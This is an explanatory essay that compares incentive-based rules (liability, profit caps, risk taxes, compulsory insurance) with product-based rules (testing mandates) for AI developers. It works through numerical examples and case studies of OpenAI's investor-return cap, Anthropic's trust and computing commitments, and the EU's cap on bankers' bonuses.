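# Regulating AI developers' incentives or regulating their products

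## What separates a rule on incentives from a rule on products

Governments can try to reduce the risks that AI developers take in two broad ways. Incentive-based regulation changes what a firm or its staff gain or lose from taking risks and leaves the choice of precautions to them. Examples are a law that makes a developer pay for the damage its system causes and a cap on what investors may earn. Product-based regulation sets conditions that a system must meet before or while it is on the market, such as a compulsory test or release approval, which bars a developer from offering a system to the public until a regulator allows it. Much of the current argument concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, but most of the economics behind it is older and comes from work on pollution, accidents and nuclear power.

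Both approaches assume that, without regulation, a profit-seeking developer takes more risk than society would choose. That is plausible, but the reasons matter because a policy that addresses one can fail to address another.

### Why a developer takes too much risk

The basic reason is the externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction and is missing from the firm's accounts. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) illustrates this with a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a possible brake fault. Drivers have a reason to pay for good brakes. Pedestrians are also at risk but take no part in the sale, so the carmaker's revenue does not reflect what safe brakes are worth to them. For AI, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system used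 to make non-consensual intimate imagery. The victims bear the psychological and social harm, which is not included in the developer's cost of making the system. The report adds that the incentive to prevent harm weakens further where the harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

Markets give firms some incentive to make safe products, because a firm that sells unsafe ones loses customers and reputation, at least where customers can tell. Askell and colleagues doubt that customers can tell much about the safety of AI products, because consumers cannot inspect aviation software themselves and a complex machine-learning model is no easier to inspect.

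Competition adds to the problem when it rewards speed. Testing takes time and money, and the delay hurts a firm most where the first to market gains a lasting lead. Bengio and colleagues write that a developer today that holds back a model for further tests risks losing market share to a less cautious rival. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is little evidence on how well these work in the long run. It is also unclear how strong the competitive pressure is. Askell and colleagues concede that late entrants sometimes do better because they can draw on the pioneer's research, and they present their analysis as a study of pessimistic scenarios. To get a worst case, they also treat firms as pure profit-seekers, an assumption they do not find plausible.

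Competition does not always erode safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a single provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. When the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty. In this model, competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The provider may spend too little, because it recovers only part of the value of its safety work through access fees. But the agencies already bear the costs of these accidents, and Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks. The result is therefore compatible with the pessimistic one about competition and safety, since competition can strengthen a firm's response to the costs it bears without giving it a reason to reduce the costs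 it doesn't.

Making a firm pay for the harm it causes doesn't give it enough reason to be careful when the harm could exceed what it can pay. Lawyers call an injurer judgment-proof when its assets are smaller than the damages it could owe. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with assets of $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, since a court can take no more than that. For the same reason, an electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, and may then spend too little on running it safely.

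Let x be the cost of care, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and L the loss. The socially optimal x minimises x + p(x)L. A risk-neutral firm that must pay for any harm it causes, but has assets y smaller than L, minimises x + p(x)y. It therefore spends too little on care, and the smaller its assets, the less it spends.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies the idea to frontier AI and cites strong empirical evidence of the effect from environmental liability. Whether a frontier developer is judgment-proof depends on the accident. A company worth many billions could pay the damages for a chatbot's defamatory answer but not for a pandemic.

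*Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* (Bryan and Teodoridis, 2024) points out, however, that inventors rarely capture the full value of a breakthrough, since others copy it and build on it. A firm that bears all the harm and receives only part of the benefit will innovate too little. A developer therefore moves too fast only if its haste causes outsiders more additional harm than benefit. The harm and the benefit are both hard to estimate for a technology this new.

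### What triggers each kind of rule

The simplest way to tell the two kinds of regulation apart is by what triggers them. A product-based rule applies because of a fact about the system. If the system lacks or fails a required test, the developer may not lawfully sell it until that changes. An incentive-based rule depends on money, harm or risk, and applies when the firm earns more than a ceiling, somebody suffers damage, or the firm creates a danger that the state has put a price on. The firm may go on selling, but it keeps less of its earnings or pays more.

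Some incentive-based rules limit gains. A profit cap limits what the firm or its investors may take out, and a pay cap limits what the staff may earn. Other rules charge the firm for harm or risk, and the most familiar of these is liability. Under strict liability the firm pays for harm it caused even if it took reasonable care, while under a negligence rule it pays only if its care fell short. A Pigouvian tax equals the harm an activity imposes on others, and the textbook example is a tax on a factory that pollutes a river. A bond is money that the firm deposits in advance and forfeits if harm occurs.

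Profit caps, damages and taxes on risk require different information. An official enforcing a profit cap needs reliable accounts. A court that awards damages must establish who caused the harm and how large it was, and a government that taxes risk has to estimate the harm before it happens.

The word "cap" can be confusing because it refers to two kinds of rule with opposite effects. An incentive cap limits what investors, firms or staff can gain, which makes a gamble less attractive. A liability cap limits what a firm must pay for harm it causes, which makes the gamble cheaper. Dari Mattiacci (2003) treats legal liability caps and limited assets as two sources of the same threshold, beyond which further harm costs the injurer nothing. Liability caps still appear in proposals for AI. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, uses nuclear power as a model and argues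 that frontier developers should bear strict but limited liability for catastrophic events, with compulsory insurance partly to deal with developers who could not otherwise pay.

Rules on incentives and rules on products can both act before or after harm occurs, so timing does not distinguish them. *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer from the Institute for Law & AI, sorts interventions into those that prevent harm and those that respond to it, and puts liability in both groups because the threat of a lawsuit shapes conduct beforehand. A tax on risk works through money even though it applies before any harm, and an order to withdraw a dangerous model is a rule about the product even though it may come after the damage.

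A fine for breaking a product standard is harder to classify. If a developer is fined for releasing a model without a required test, the fine costs money, as a tax does, but the state of the product triggers it, and the law forbids the untested release rather than allowing it for a fee. Cooter (1999), in *Punitive Damages, Social Norms, and Economic Analysis*, explains how the amount should depend on whether the law permits or forbids the act. If the law permits an act on condition of payment, the payment should equal the victim's loss, and the actor is free to decide whether going ahead is worth that amount. If the law forbids the act, the penalty should exceed the wrongdoer's gain so that the act is never profitable.

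The fine therefore belongs to product-based regulation if it is large enough. If it is smaller than the gain from skipping the test, a firm can treat it as a fee, and the rule then works as an incentive-based rule even though it is written as a product-based one. Living Economics' *Prices and Sanctions?* gives the example of parking fines, which many people treat as the price of a convenience. The fine must be larger when enforcement is imperfect. If a regulator catches one breach in three, the fine must be more than three times the gain.

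Product liability is an incentive-based rule, even though it requires courts to examine products, sometimes in great detail. It makes a manufacturer pay for harm done by a defective product. The court examines the product only after somebody has been harmed, and the usual outcome is a payment, so a firm that is willing to keep paying may keep selling. The distinction is less clear where liability depends on fault. Judges come close to setting product standards, case by case, when they find that a careful developer would have run a certain test.

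### A numerical illustration

The numbers in this example are made up to show how the tools differ. A developer can release a system now and earn 100, with a 5% chance of an accident. If it tests first, it earns 70, because testing costs money and delays sales, but the chance of an accident falls to 1%. An accident does 1,000 of harm to other people, so the expected harm is 50 without testing and 10 with it.

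Society, which counts the firm's earnings and the other people's losses together, does better with testing: 70 − 10 = 60, against 100 − 50 = 50. The firm counts only its earnings and prefers to release, 100 against 70. (The sums leave out the wider benefits that Bryan and Teodoridis stress. If prompt release brought outsiders more than 10 in extra benefit, society would prefer it too.)

| Rule | Firm's expected gain if it releases now | Firm's expected gain if it tests first | What the firm does |
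|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 100 | 70 | Releases |
| Full liability | 50 | 60 | Tests |
| Liability limited to assets of 500 | 75 | 65 | Releases |
| 50% profit tax alone | 50 | 35 | Releases |
| Cap of 60 on gains alone | 60 | 60 | Indifferent |
| Cap of 60, with 500 at stake | 35 | 55 | Tests |
| Testing mandate | Unlawful | 70 | Tests |

Full liability works because it makes the firm's expected costs equal to society's. A firm with only 500 to lose expects to pay damages of 25 if it releases without testing and 5 if it tests first. Testing costs 30, more than the 20 it saves in damages, so the firm still does better by not testing. Under strict liability, testing is worthwhile only if the firm has more than 750 in assets. Under a negligence rule, the threshold falls to 600 because a firm that has tested owes nothing. In Shavell's model, too, the judgment-proof problem is less severe under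 negligence than under strict liability.

A rich firm behaves like the firm with 500 if half of all accidents never lead to a successful claim. That is a realistic worry for AI. Bengio and colleagues note that harms are hard to trace to specific design choices and that responsibility is spread across model developers, application builders, deployers and users. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through the case of an AI agent that places a harmful order and repeats it forty times before anyone checks. The vendor's web page, the model, the authority the company gave the agent and the slow review all contributed. Without a record linking the agent's decisions to its actions, a court cannot divide the blame among those responsible.

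A charge on the risk itself can work even when a firm has too few assets to cover the harm it might cause. A tax of 50 on an untested release and 10 on a tested one gives the firm the same expected costs as full liability, and the firm never has to find 1,000. Compulsory insurance can do the same if the insurer can see whether the firm tested, since fair premiums would also be 50 and 10. The insurance has to be compulsory because a firm with 500 in assets would spend half of each premium covering losses that it would otherwise leave to the victims. If the insurer cannot see whether the firm tested, it must charge the same premium either way, and the firm releases without testing. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance as solutions to the judgment-proof problem*, draws the same contrast between insurers who can observe care and insurers who cannot.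 He adds that such requirements may keep some firms with few assets out of an activity, which can be a loss.

The profit tax fails because it halves both figures, so the riskier choice stays ahead. The cap does more because it removes only earnings above 60, and so takes the most from the untested release. But a firm that earns 60 either way has no reason to test unless it also has something to lose. If it has 500 at stake, an untested release costs it 20 more in expected damages, and the cap has removed the 30 in extra earnings that used to outweigh them. Any measure that shrinks the earnings gap below 20 has this effect. Even the profit tax, which shrinks it to 15, would work when the firm has 500 at stake, as long as the firm could not deduct damages from its taxable profit.

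The cap can also deter a firm from building a worthwhile system. Suppose the system takes 58 to develop and the firm has not yet decided whether to build it. Once tested, the system is worth 60 − 58 = 2 to society, so it is just worth having. The capped firm with 500 at stake expects 55, which does not cover 58, so it builds nothing. A looser cap, anywhere between 63 and 90, would make that firm both build and test. But to find that range, a regulator must know the firm's costs, its likely earnings and the odds of an accident, which is far more than it needs to know to enforce a cap once set. Product rules can also drive firms out, as in Tsoy's model, where a strict minimum safety level may cause the model provider to leave the market.

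The testing mandate works whatever the firm's assets, and no victim has to sue. But the regulator must know which test is worth requiring and be able to observe that the firm ran it. The mandate's value also depends heavily on the quality of the test. Society breaks even if testing lowers the chance of an accident only to 2%, and loses if it lowers the chance only to 4%, because it then gives up 30 of earnings to avoid 10 of expected harm. The assumption that testing cuts the risk to a fifth is generous, because Bengio and colleagues report an "evaluation gap" in general-purpose AI, where results from tests before release do not reliably predict how a system performs in use.

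A mandate also doesn't make the firm pay for the risk that remains. If development costs 66, the tested system is worth 60 − 66 = −6 to society, but the firm makes 70 − 66 = 4 and builds it. If the firm also has 500 at stake, its expected gain before the development cost is only 65, so it drops the project. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, makes the general case for using both liability and regulation, because regulators know too little about risk and liability is weaker when injurers escape suit or cannot pay. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) argues that the weight each should carry depends on whether the authority or the firm knows more about the risk, the firm's ability to pay, its chance of escaping suit, and administrative costs.

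The mandate also succeeds in the example because the accident can happen only after release. Bengio and colleagues note that leading AI companies have internal systems more capable than those available to the public. A condition on release cannot prevent the harm that internal deployment can cause, where a developer uses a model inside the company before or without releasing it to the public. This is one argument for entity-based regulation, which applies to the whole company, including its internal work. Liability can also cover such harm, because a victim may sue even if the system was never on sale, but only up to what the firm can pay.

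## OpenAI's cap on investor returns, 2019 to 2025

The main evidence on incentive caps in AI comes from one that OpenAI imposed on itself. From 2019 to 2025, the company limited what its investors and employees could earn from its success. It then dropped the limit, so the case helps show both how a cap is supposed to work and what puts it under strain.

### How the cap worked

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. By 2019 its leaders expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, and as TechCrunch observed at the time, a nonprofit was unlikely to raise that much. They created a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control that could take investors' money.

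OpenAI announced in March 2019 that investors and employees could receive returns only up to a ceiling, which it negotiated with each investor in advance. The ceiling for first-round investors was 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected to set lower ones in later rounds. Anything above the ceiling went to the nonprofit. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the company, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including decisions about payouts.

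An investor who put in $10 million under the 100-fold cap could receive at most $1 billion. If the stake paid out $400 million, the investor would keep all of it, as in any other company. If it paid out $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive the other $2 billion, so the investor would gain nothing from any increase beyond $1 billion.

Gad Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (2026), finds two purposes for the cap in OpenAI's statements. One was to share the proceeds widely, which is also the aim of the Windfall Clause, a proposed promise by AI firms to give away part of any extreme profits. The other was to get investors and staff to balance "commerciality with safety and sustainability" rather than pursue profit alone. As Weiss reconstructs the reasoning, most people will give up some money to protect the public but may stop doing so when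 the potential profit is large enough, so the cap rules out the largest gains.

A 100-fold cap is very high, and TechCrunch reported concern that the company's profits were limited in name only. Later investors probably had lower caps. Weiss cites a rumour in the press that Microsoft's return on the $1 billion it invested in 2019 was capped at 20 times. A forum post, *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, cites press reports from 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate the cap would double about every four years, so investors could have earned much more by waiting.

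### How it ended

As OpenAI's need for capital grew, its investors wanted the structure changed. Weiss quotes a Reuters report that a $6.6 billion funding round in 2024 depended on OpenAI changing its structure and removing the cap within two years. In December 2024 OpenAI published a plan to turn the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' financial interests. Under the plan, the nonprofit would have given up control in exchange for shares.

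In April 2025 a group of AI researchers, legal scholars and others, including three Nobel laureates, published an open letter called "Not for Private Gain", asking the attorneys general of Delaware and California to stop the restructuring. Nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations sent California's attorney general a separate petition the same month. OpenAI told him in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus.

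The attorneys general had a say because OpenAI was a charity, not because of any AI law. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gives Attorney General Kathy Jennings's account of the review. She opened it on 9 October 2024, hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. After the two pressed OpenAI, it announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. On 28 October 2025 Jennings said she would not object to the revised plan.

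She attached eight commitments. The nonprofit alone appoints the new corporation's directors, and it can remove them. On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can require precautions and can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair may not sit on the corporation's board but may attend its meetings. Other commitments cover the nonprofit's access to OpenAI's technology and advance notice to the attorney general of major governance changes.

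None of the eight deals with a limit on returns. OpenAI announced that all shareholders now own ordinary stock that rises in proportion to the company's value. Weiss takes this to suggest that OpenAI removed or changed the caps, while most reporters treat them as gone. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and the right to more if the company's value rises far enough. If OpenAI does moderately well, the nonprofit is probably better off than under the old arrangement, because its shares are worth something at any valuation. If OpenAI becomes extremely profitable, the nonprofit could have received far more under the old arrangement, which entitled it to everything above the caps.

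Jennings listed fair financial treatment of the nonprofit among her aims. She seems to have treated the nonprofit's claim on excess profits as an asset that OpenAI could exchange at a fair price. The safeguard she protected was the power to stop a release. This power resembles release approval, except that a committee inside the organisation exercises it.

### Weiss's case against caps

Weiss thinks caps are unreliable in principle, whatever their level. He declines to judge the idea by OpenAI and Anthropic because two firms are too few to generalise from, but OpenAI's record is still relevant to his premises.

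A cap can influence only investors who care mainly about the return on their shares. Weiss argues that the largest investors in AI startups often want something else, such as early access to technology or a customer for their cloud services. Deals involving corporate investors accounted for 89.7% of the capital invested in generative AI startups in 2023. In a survey of 79 corporate venture funds, only 11% ranked financial goals above strategic ones.

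Microsoft fits this description well. As part of the 2025 restructuring, Fortune (2025) reported, OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until the arrival of human-level AI is verified, whichever comes first. The $250 billion is revenue, not profit, and OpenAI agreed to it in the same deal that ended the caps. But even a 10% margin would bring Microsoft $25 billion, more than the $20 billion that the rumoured ceiling would have allowed on its first $1 billion. (Microsoft later invested much more, under ceilings that OpenAI never disclosed.)

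The premise fits other shareholders less well. Venture funds and employees have no cloud service to sell to OpenAI, and the backers of the 2024 round probably would not have bargained over the cap if returns hardly mattered to them. A government that wanted a cap to constrain every investor would have to examine the firm's contracts with its owners as well as its profits.

Weiss's next premise is that a cap makes investors averse to risk, including risks worth taking for safety. He imagines a startup worth $100 million with two equal owners, each of whom can veto safety decisions. A proposed safety feature has an even chance of raising the firm's value to $120 million, by averting lawsuits, or lowering it to $90 million, because it costs more than it saves. The firm gains $5 million on average, so an uncapped owner expects to gain $2.5 million and votes for the feature. An owner capped at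 $50 million gains nothing in the good outcome and loses $5 million in the bad one. This owner expects to lose $2.5 million and votes against the feature unless concern for the public outweighs that loss.

The effect depends on the size of the cap. With a cap of $500 million, both owners vote the same way because neither expects to reach it. With a cap of $5 million, the capped owner receives $5 million whatever happens, so even a little concern for the public is enough to decide that owner's vote.

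The arithmetic is right, but it depends on treating safety as a gamble with an upside. Many precautions are more like insurance, because they cost money now and make a disaster less likely. Suppose the startup has a 90% chance of being worth $110 million and a 10% chance of an accident that leaves it worth $10 million. A precaution would prevent the accident and make the firm worth $98 million for certain. The same capped owner would favour the precaution, and the uncapped owner would oppose it.

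| Proposal | Expected change for an uncapped owner | Expected change for an owner capped at $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| Weiss's safety feature: $120 million or $90 million, in place of a certain $100 million | +$2.5 million | −$2.5 million |
| A precaution: a certain $98 million, in place of a 90% chance of $110 million and a 10% chance of $10 million | −$1 million | +$3.5 million |

A capped owner would also vote against a reckless release with the same odds as Weiss's safety feature. The cap discourages high-variance bets in general, so it helps prevent dangerous gambles but also discourages safety work that is a long shot. Long-term research into making AI controllable may well be a long shot, so Weiss's worry is reasonable.

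OpenAI's history is inconclusive. Its investors had no formal veto of the kind in the example, and for most of the period their returns were probably too far below the cap for it to change their attitude to risk. No capped investor is publicly known to have opposed a safety measure because of the cap.

The premise best supported by the record is that informal control often outweighs formal control. Anyone who supplies money, computing power or talent that a startup cannot replace can threaten to withdraw it. Weiss shows that even directors who care only about the public may give way. Suppose a product would be worth 5 to society as it stands and 15 with an added safety feature, and an investor threatens to let the firm fail unless it releases the product at once. The directors will release it without the feature, because 5 is better than nothing.

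In November 2023 the nonprofit's board used its full legal authority to dismiss Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive. Almost all staff signed a letter threatening to resign, Microsoft announced that Altman would lead a new AI team there, and investors considered writing their stakes down to zero. The board reinstated him five days later, and three of the four directors who had supported his removal lost their seats. The fate of the cap also supports Weiss, because investors had no formal right to remove it but could make new funding conditional on its removal.

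The restructuring is also evidence for the other side. OpenAI had announced that the nonprofit would give up control, and two officials with no stake in the company got that decision reversed. Formal rights seem to hold better when someone outside the firm can enforce them and has little to fear from its threats. It is unclear how much the nonprofit will use its control. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted a critic, Weissman, who called that control "illusory" because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Altman's dismissal was arguably a failed attempt to do so.

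### The case for the cap

OpenAI and its investors agreed on the cap themselves, so no official had to work out where to set it. For several years, at least, the cap did not stop OpenAI from raising money. Microsoft alone had reportedly committed more than $13 billion by 2024. Weiss expects caps to make hiring harder and to put off venture funds, which count on a few enormous successes to pay for many failures. But he accepts that a famous startup can get terms that an ordinary one cannot. That difference matters less as an objection if caps are meant to restrain frontier developers, who are few and mostly famous. However, Weiss also notes that investors gained bargaining power as OpenAI's capital needs grew, and the most advanced developers need the most capital.

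The cap never came close to binding in cash terms, since there is no public record of an investor receiving close to 100 times the original stake. Measured by OpenAI's valuation, it may have been much closer. Investors valued the company at about $300 billion in spring 2025, so anyone who had bought in at a $3 billion valuation would have reached the 100-fold cap by then, before accounting for dilution from later share sales. OpenAI has not published the figures needed to check this.

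The investors' effort to remove the cap is better evidence that it mattered, because they would have had little reason to remove a limit they never expected to reach. Weiss makes a similar point about critics who thought the caps were too high to have any effect. But this shows only that the cap affected the value of the shares. Nobody has identified a case in which the cap led OpenAI to hold back a model or run a test.

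The cap was also voluntary, which explains a good deal of how it ended. OpenAI's rivals had no such limit, so investors who disliked it could put their money elsewhere, and OpenAI was free to negotiate a new structure when it needed more capital. A legal cap on every frontier developer in a country would close off both of those options there. It would also bring back the difficulty of choosing the number. OpenAI's experience is therefore weak evidence against a compulsory cap and stronger evidence against relying on a firm's promise to keep one. (The ceilings applied to employees as well, but European limits on bankers' bonuses offer a much better test of rules on staff pay.)

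### Anthropic's trust and its computing contracts

Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees in 2021, left its investors' returns uncapped but gave a trust power over its board. According to Weiss, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, who serve one-year terms and elect their successors. The trust owns a special class of share that carries almost no claim on profits but lets the trustees elect a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

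Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after raising a record $81.3 billion in its offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares opened at $111.50, against an offer price of $83, and the company's value reached about $2 trillion. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reported that the shares then lost some of their gain.

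Ordinary shareholders have little formal power to demand faster releases. The trustees elect four of the seven directors, and the seven co-founders hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them. If so, the trust constrains outside investors more than it constrains the people who run the company.

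Informal pressure from investors is harder to prevent. Amazon and Google each hold stakes worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, and both sell Anthropic computing power. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which design AI chips, bought shares in a private sale alongside the offering. These investors profit when Anthropic uses more computing power, whatever happens to the share price, so Weiss's point about other profit channels would apply even if Anthropic capped returns on its shares.

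Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI on terms running into 2029. Anthropic planned to spend $518 billion on cloud services, computing and infrastructure, according to a September 2026 draft prospectus cited in Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings*. By November, The Tech Portal reports, its purchase and lease commitments came to about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months.

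Those payments make it costly for Anthropic to pause. It owes about $5.8 billion a month over the next year, slightly more than its monthly revenue of about $5.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic also had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the offering and the private sale add roughly $105 billion. It could afford to hold back a new model for some months while its existing models kept earning revenue. A pause long enough for customers to leave would be far harder to sustain, because the commitments are nearly four times that cash.

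Anthropic links revenue to frequent releases. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that the company described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models in its draft prospectus as necessary to stay competitive. The company added that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and researchers.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive, gave the opposite assurance on the day of the listing. In a statement carried by Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, he said that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe, and that the new money made this easier. He has a point about the money, since a company with large reserves can better afford a delay. But thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will not slow down unless the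 rest of the industry does too. Anthropic is also bound by contract to pay for computing power, while Amodei or a successor could withdraw his public promise.

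## The European Union's cap on bankers' bonuses

The European Union's cap on bankers' bonuses is a law that applies to staff, unlike OpenAI's cap on investors' returns, which was a private promise that the company could renegotiate. Economists have about a decade of data on the bonus cap, and nothing comparable exists for AI.

### What the rule limits

Since January 2014, the EU has capped some bank employees' bonuses at 100% of their fixed pay, or 200% if shareholders agree. Fixed pay means salary and allowances that the bank sets in advance and cannot withdraw. The cap covers senior managers and "material risk takers", such as traders, whose decisions can change how much risk the bank carries.

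The cap is based on the theory that bonuses encourage excessive risk because they reward gains but cannot fall below zero. Suppose a hypothetical trader receives 1% of any profit and can place a bet with a 90% chance of earning the bank €100 million and a 10% chance of losing it €2 billion. On average, the bank loses €110 million and the trader receives a bonus of €900,000. Shareholders may not object enough, because they can lose only what they invested and a government may rescue the bank. If it does, taxpayers bear part of the loss, which makes that part an externality.

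Theorists disagree about whether a cap helps. Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner (2018) review the models in *Effectiveness and (In)Efficiencies of Compensation Regulation*. In Hakenes and Schnabel's model, a bonus cap restores the socially best level of risk when bailouts are likely. In Carlson and Lazrak's, higher guaranteed pay works like insurance, so a cautious manager becomes more willing to take risks. Before the EU's cap took effect, *Regulating Banking Bonuses in the European Union* predicted that the cap would raise fixed pay, make banks more vulnerable in downturns and leave excessive risk-taking unchanged.

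Much depends on the fact that the law caps a ratio and not an amount, so a bank can raise the ceiling on bonuses by raising salaries. Take an invented executive with fixed pay of €1 million and a maximum bonus of €4 million, who usually earns half the maximum. To comply with the 200% limit and keep the executive's expected pay the same, the bank can rewrite the contract like this:

| € million | Before the cap | After the cap |
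|---|---|---|
| Fixed pay | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Maximum bonus | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Expected bonus | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Expected total pay | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Highest possible total pay | 5.0 | 4.5 |

The executive can still earn €3 million by hitting targets and now has half a million more that no failure can touch.

### What happened to pay, turnover and risk

Banks roughly offset the lower bonuses by raising fixed pay. Colonnello and his co-authors collected the contracts of executive directors at 45 large banks in 14 EU countries from 2010 to 2016. In 2013, 24 of these executives, at nine banks, had contracts that allowed bonuses above 200% of fixed pay, in some cases around 700%. The economists compared changes in pay and turnover for this group with those for executives whose contracts already complied. Relative to the others, the affected executives received about €0.5 million less in bonuses after the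 cap, but their fixed pay rose, and their expected total pay did not change significantly.

*Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules* (Sakalauskaite and Harris, 2022) found the same shift among a wider group of staff at six major UK banks between 2014 and 2019. Total pay for the bankers most affected by the cap grew no more slowly than before. *CP15/22* (Prudential Regulation Authority, 2022), the consultation paper in which the UK's bank regulators proposed to abolish the cap, explains that when a banker's bonus came close to the 200% limit, fixed pay grew unusually fast the following year. This growth came mostly through "role-based allowances", payments attached to a job that count as fixed pay.

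The banking industry had warned that its best people would leave. Turnover among the affected executives did rise, but Colonnello and colleagues trace the increase to chief executives of poorly performing banks, which looks more like dismissal than resignation. They could not directly observe which executives resigned and which were dismissed. The lack of an exodus is also weak evidence that executives would stay under a stricter cap, because these executives had little reason to leave once their banks had made up the loss.

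The results on risk are less certain. In the 2020 version of their paper, Colonnello and his co-authors found that the affected banks became riskier than the others on several measures. The price of insuring their debt against default rose relative to the price of insuring their governments' debt. Their beta, which measures how strongly a share moves with the whole market, also rose, as did two estimates of how badly a bank would fare in a financial crisis. A third crisis measure, each bank's contribution to risk in the whole system, did not change significantly, and neither did share returns or their volatility.

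However, only nine banks had affected executives, and the cap coincided with new capital rules and the aftermath of the European debt crisis. The published version, *Compensation Regulation in Banking* (Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner, 2023), is more modest, reporting no reduction in risk-taking and describing its evidence as "only suggestive". *Deregulating Banker Pay* (De Angelis, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) adds that most EU banks outside the UK already paid bonuses below the limit, so the cap was unlikely to change much there. It also notes that executives' contracts may reveal little about traders' incentives.

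The best evidence for bonus caps comes from the laboratory. The Bank of England ran an experiment with university students, and City AM's *Bank of England paper says banker bonus cap can reduce excessive risk-taking* quotes its conclusion that "appropriately designed" limits could reduce excessive risk-taking. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, the effect can be much weaker when pay depends on beating one's peers, as it often does in finance. The regulator also notes that in such experiments nobody raises fixed pay to make up for the smaller bonus. The studies suggest that limiting what a person can gain may reduce risk-taking, but that the EU's rule hardly limited bankers' gains.

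### Why the United Kingdom removed the cap

The UK's regulators had opposed the cap when the EU negotiated it, and after Brexit they were free to drop it. Their main reasons were that higher fixed pay leaves a bank with costs it cannot cut in a downturn, ties a smaller share of pay to performance, and reduces the amount a bank can withhold or reclaim if a banker's decisions turn out badly. They also argued that the cap made it harder to recruit from technology firms and from financial centres such as New York, Hong Kong and Singapore, which have no such limit.

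They conceded that removing the cap could raise total pay for some staff and so encourage them to take excessive risks. They thought this danger was small because other rules on pay and on managers' personal responsibility would remain, and they saw no evidence that the cap had reduced risk in practice.

In 2018, Michel Barnier, the EU's chief Brexit negotiator, defended limits on bankers' pay. De Angelis and his co-authors quote him as arguing that taxpayers had ultimately borne the risks of the financial crisis and that bankers' pay had set the wrong incentives. That is a good reason to limit bonuses, but it doesn't answer the complaint that banks had moved the money into fixed pay. One of the twelve respondents to the UK consultation came closer to answering it. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, this respondent wanted other measures to achieve the cap's original aims, such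 as a ban on role-based allowances and more disclosure. A ban on allowances would have closed the most popular route around the cap, but banks could still have raised salaries. To close that route too, a government would have to limit total pay, which the EU never tried to do.

The cap ended in the UK on 31 October 2023. De Angelis and his co-authors compared UK banks with EU banks, which remained under the cap, around the government's 2022 announcement that it meant to repeal the rule and the regulators' final decision a year later. Over the next two years, total pay for top managers at UK banks rose by about 18.7% relative to their EU counterparts. Variable pay rose by 32.1% and fixed pay fell by 15.4%. The banks that had relied most on bonuses in 2013 returned to them most strongly, after almost ten years under the cap.

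Measures of the banks' exposure to extreme losses did not clearly worsen, though the cost of insuring their debt may have begun to rise slowly in early 2025. The banks' borrowing rose relative to their own capital, and their beta rose by about 0.3 after the first announcement and 0.2 after the second. Share prices did not benefit. De Angelis and his co-authors suggest that the cap had restrained a bidding war for staff, which resumed when the cap ended and absorbed any gain from more flexible contracts.

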